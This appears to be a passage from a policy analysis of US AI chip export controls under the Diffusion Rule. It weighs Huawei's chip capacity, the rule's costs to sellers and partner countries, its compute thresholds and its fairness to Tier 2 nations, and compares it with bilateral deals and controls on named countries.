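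The Council on Foreign Relations says that even if Huawei increased its output a hundredfold by 2027, it would still produce less than half as much as Nvidia. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimates, which imply that a thirteenfold increase would bring Huawei to half of Nvidia's 2026 level.

China's own data centres are also small by American standards. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that one of the country's largest, in Inner Mongolia, has the computing power of 81,000 H100s. That is about 7% of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026). Horinger needs about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, compared with about 1.3 for an H100 in Nvidia's eight-chip server. A foreign customer with similar Huawei hardware would therefore pay for more electricity to do the same work.

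These figures make it very unlikely that China could replace Nvidia across Tier 2 in the next few years. But the default cap was so small that China could supply a few countries it particularly wanted to win over, if it accepted a worse shortage at home. About 6% of Huawei's 2026 output would fill one country's default cap. China has supported exporters before; the Foundation for American Innovation cites 81 billion yuan in state bank loans to three Chinese green-technology companies.

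Customers would also have to want Chinese chips. Epoch AI describes the software for them as bug-prone and poorly documented, and expects even Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years. Huawei is more competitive at running finished models than at training them, because running them often depends on how fast a chip can read its memory. Epoch AI calculates that if Huawei's 950DT costs about $20,000 and Nvidia's B300 about $40,000, the two offer the same memory bandwidth per dollar. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run some popular models and are beginning to train others. A ministry or hospital in a Tier 2 country would mostly run models, so Huawei's weakness in training might not deter it.

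American policy has complicated the test. According to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, when BIS dropped the Diffusion Rule, it warned that using certain Huawei Ascend chips risked violating US export controls, with penalties that could include prison. The warning may have deterred foreign buyers who would otherwise have tried the chips.

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security also eased its review of some chip sales to China itself. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips, exported to China in 2026, would provide more computing power than China could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. An H200 has about the same TPP as an H100, so three million would provide more than three times the TPP of Huawei's output for the year. The Council warns that Chinese companies could then build data centres abroad to compete with American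 ones. If they did, selling chips to China could help Chinese suppliers in Tier 2 more than capping sales to Malaysia would.

Output figures do not show where Huawei's chips end up, so repeating the search of foreign data centres that Heim described would test the prediction more directly.

### Trust among partners

The tiers offended Poland and divided the EU's single market, but it is less clear whether they would have changed what those countries did. Egan was sympathetic to the view that the rule eroded trust in the United States to follow open market rules. She expected the damage to appear mostly in other technology trade, because the supply chain for advanced chips is too narrow and specialised for another country to rebuild. She compared it with critical minerals, where the United States and its partners had complained for eight or nine years about depending on China but had still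 not diversified much.

CSIS took the risk more seriously. It thought Tier 2 countries might build a modest AI industry of their own rather than side with Washington or Beijing. They could pool computing power across a region, for example, or design simpler chips for particular industrial uses. They might also rely more on open models. The Diffusion Rule did not control the weights of these models, and China is a leading supplier of them. CSIS noted that American sanctions on Huawei and ZTE in 2019 had set off China's drive for self-sufficiency.

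Resentment of the tiers is well documented, but there is little evidence that they caused a realignment. CSIS acknowledged that most efforts to build AI chips on RISC-V, an open chip design standard, were at an early stage, and the rule ended before any country had to choose. If partners now reduce their dependence on American technology, it will be hard to blame the tiers in particular, since CSIS also pointed to wider American economic pressure on allies such as Canada.

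### Costs to sellers

Nvidia, Oracle and the Semiconductor Industry Association criticised the rule, and complying with it was a real burden. According to CSIS, US export controls had already grown by several hundred pages in 30 months. A seller could reasonably question why it needed a certificate from a Portuguese university to keep chips out of China.

BIS answered that the rule focused on frontier AI and would leave most trade "largely unimpeded". That was mostly fair for small orders but less so for Oracle, whose planned investment in Malaysia would probably have put it over the 7% limit. To keep the project, Oracle would have had to expand in the United States or other Tier 1 countries as well.

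Nvidia might have lost little at first. Anthropic noted that demand for chips exceeded supply, and while that lasted, Nvidia could sell chips barred from Malaysia to buyers elsewhere, such as in Texas. Its losses would have grown once supply caught up. In the meantime, CSIS expected some of the data centres planned for South-East Asia to move to Australia, so much of the cost would have fallen on particular countries and cloud companies, and others would have gained at their expense.

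The security benefit would also have varied by country. Reviewing a large order from a new company in Malaysia might well have prevented a diversion, while the same review in Portugal would probably have found nothing unless smugglers had moved there.

### Limits set years in advance

To set a limit in January 2025, BIS had to guess what chips and clusters would exist in 2027. It tried to keep approved national operators about 12 months behind the frontier. Epoch AI's record of the largest data centres gives a rough check on how well that would have worked.

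| End of | National operator's limit (H100-equivalents) | When the largest data centre passed that size | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 100,000 | September 2024 | 16 months |
| June 2026 | 170,000 | February 2025 | 16 months |
| 2026 | 270,000 | June 2025 | 18 months |
| 2027 | 320,000 | About October 2025, on the seven-month trend | 26 months |

The comparison is imperfect because the limit covered everything an operator had in one country, while the record covers a single site. The schedule would have kept up fairly well with the largest clusters through 2026, but it would have fallen behind in 2027 because BIS set one limit for the whole year while those clusters kept growing.

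BIS could have corrected this in the annual reviews of the allocations it had promised. The problem was worse for the default country cap, which did not rise at all. CSIS suggested revising the thresholds every year, partly to reassure Tier 2 countries that the United States was not deliberately outpacing them.

### Fairness to Tier 2 countries

The default cap was the same regardless of population. If each country had imported the full amount, Malta would have had one H100 for every 11 people and India one for every 29,000. A small, rich country could have imported more chips than it needed, while India would have had to rely on approved operators for its 3,000-megawatt project.

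The cap would have made little difference to the poorest countries. Yemen was in the same tier as Switzerland, but it would have run out of money and electricity long before it reached the cap. CSIS expected the rule to hurt Malaysia most and India next, and named Brazil as the most affected country in Latin America. All three had serious plans to build large data centres.

BIS argued that the rule supported global development. It expected advanced AI to improve health care, education and climate research in poorer countries, and the rule left those countries free to use finished models over the internet. That access would have served a clinic that wanted a diagnostic tool, but not a government that wanted its own researchers to train models on computers that no foreign company could switch off.

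Dropping the caps has not made ownership more equal. According to Epoch AI, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Few countries could have competed with them anyway. But CSIS distinguished between telling a country it was never going to win and telling it "you are not allowed to try". Piotr Sankowski, the Warsaw computer scientist, made the same complaint.

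### Disputes over facts and over values

Better data could settle some of these disagreements. Researchers could count the Huawei chips in foreign data centres, add up the computing power that American companies install abroad, and compare how many smuggled chips pass through countries with and without a licence requirement. Huawei's output should reassure anyone who opposed caps only because they feared China would replace Nvidia, and the locations of the largest data centres should reassure anyone who supported caps only to stop data centres from leaving America.

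Even if everyone agreed that the caps would keep Malaysian operators a year or more behind the frontier and cost them several billion dollars, they could still disagree about whether the delay was worth it. Anthropic expected powerful AI as early as late 2026 and thought the first nation to build it would gain a decisive advantage, so it placed great value on a year's delay. CSIS accepted that such a short timeline might justify alienating Tier 2 countries, but thought the tiers might be too heavy-handed if the United States wanted long-term control over the world's AI infrastructure.

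Both sides say their policy makes America safer, so the dispute is not simply between security and trade. Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes a "strategy of control", which would keep the most advanced AI within a small group of US allies. The think tank AEI argues for the opposite, saying that America became the world's technological leader by making its products indispensable abroad. The government now combines the two strategies. When BIS announced its November 2026 restrictions, it also committed to promoting the global adoption of American technology for legitimate commercial purposes. A Malaysian official might reasonably object to both strategies, since one limits what Malaysia can buy and the other aims to keep it dependent on American products.

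### Three designs compared

The United States has tried to manage chip sales outside China through tiers and caps, bilateral agreements, and controls on named countries and customers. The table compares the Diffusion Rule as written, the deals with the Gulf states, and the rules in force since November 2026.

| | Tiers with caps | Bilateral agreements | Named countries and customers |
|---|---|---|---|
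| **Coverage** | Every country, with weak checks on Tier 1 and small buyers | Only countries that negotiate | Listed countries, plus data centres anywhere that rent enough computing power to Chinese companies |
| **Predictability** | Quantities published to 2027, but dropped within four months | Low until a deal is complete | Clear who needs a licence, less clear who will get one; BIS can add countries |
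| **Burden** | Some paperwork for nearly every buyer; heavy for large operators | Heavy for governments and a few large companies | Licence for a single server in listed countries; customer checks at data centres everywhere |
| **Diplomatic cost** | High and widespread, including 17 EU members | Low for countries with a deal; others may want the same terms | Concentrated on listed countries, whose companies face stricter terms than American ones there |

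Suppose a front company in India orders 10,000 H100s for a buyer in China. Under the tiers, the company would have had to apply for a licence and explain what it wanted the chips for. A bilateral system would stop the order only if India had agreed to controls of its own. The current rules would not require a licence just because the company is in India.

Of the three designs, only the tiers add paperwork for a Polish university that wants 100 chips. Any worldwide rule that let BIS catch the Indian front company would also have placed some requirement on the university, but BIS could have made that requirement much lighter by asking for a report and setting no cap.

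Under the tiers, a genuine Malaysian cloud company that wanted 60,000 H100s would have been subject to the country cap unless it became a validated end user or its government negotiated a higher allowance. It now needs a licence but faces no published ceiling, so it could receive all 60,000 or none. CSIS proposed an intermediate "Tier 2A" for countries that had invested heavily in data centres and agreed to enforce export controls more strictly. These countries would have received larger allocations and faster approval for their operators. Malaysia would then have known what it had to do to get more chips, which neither the Diffusion Rule nor its replacement spells out.
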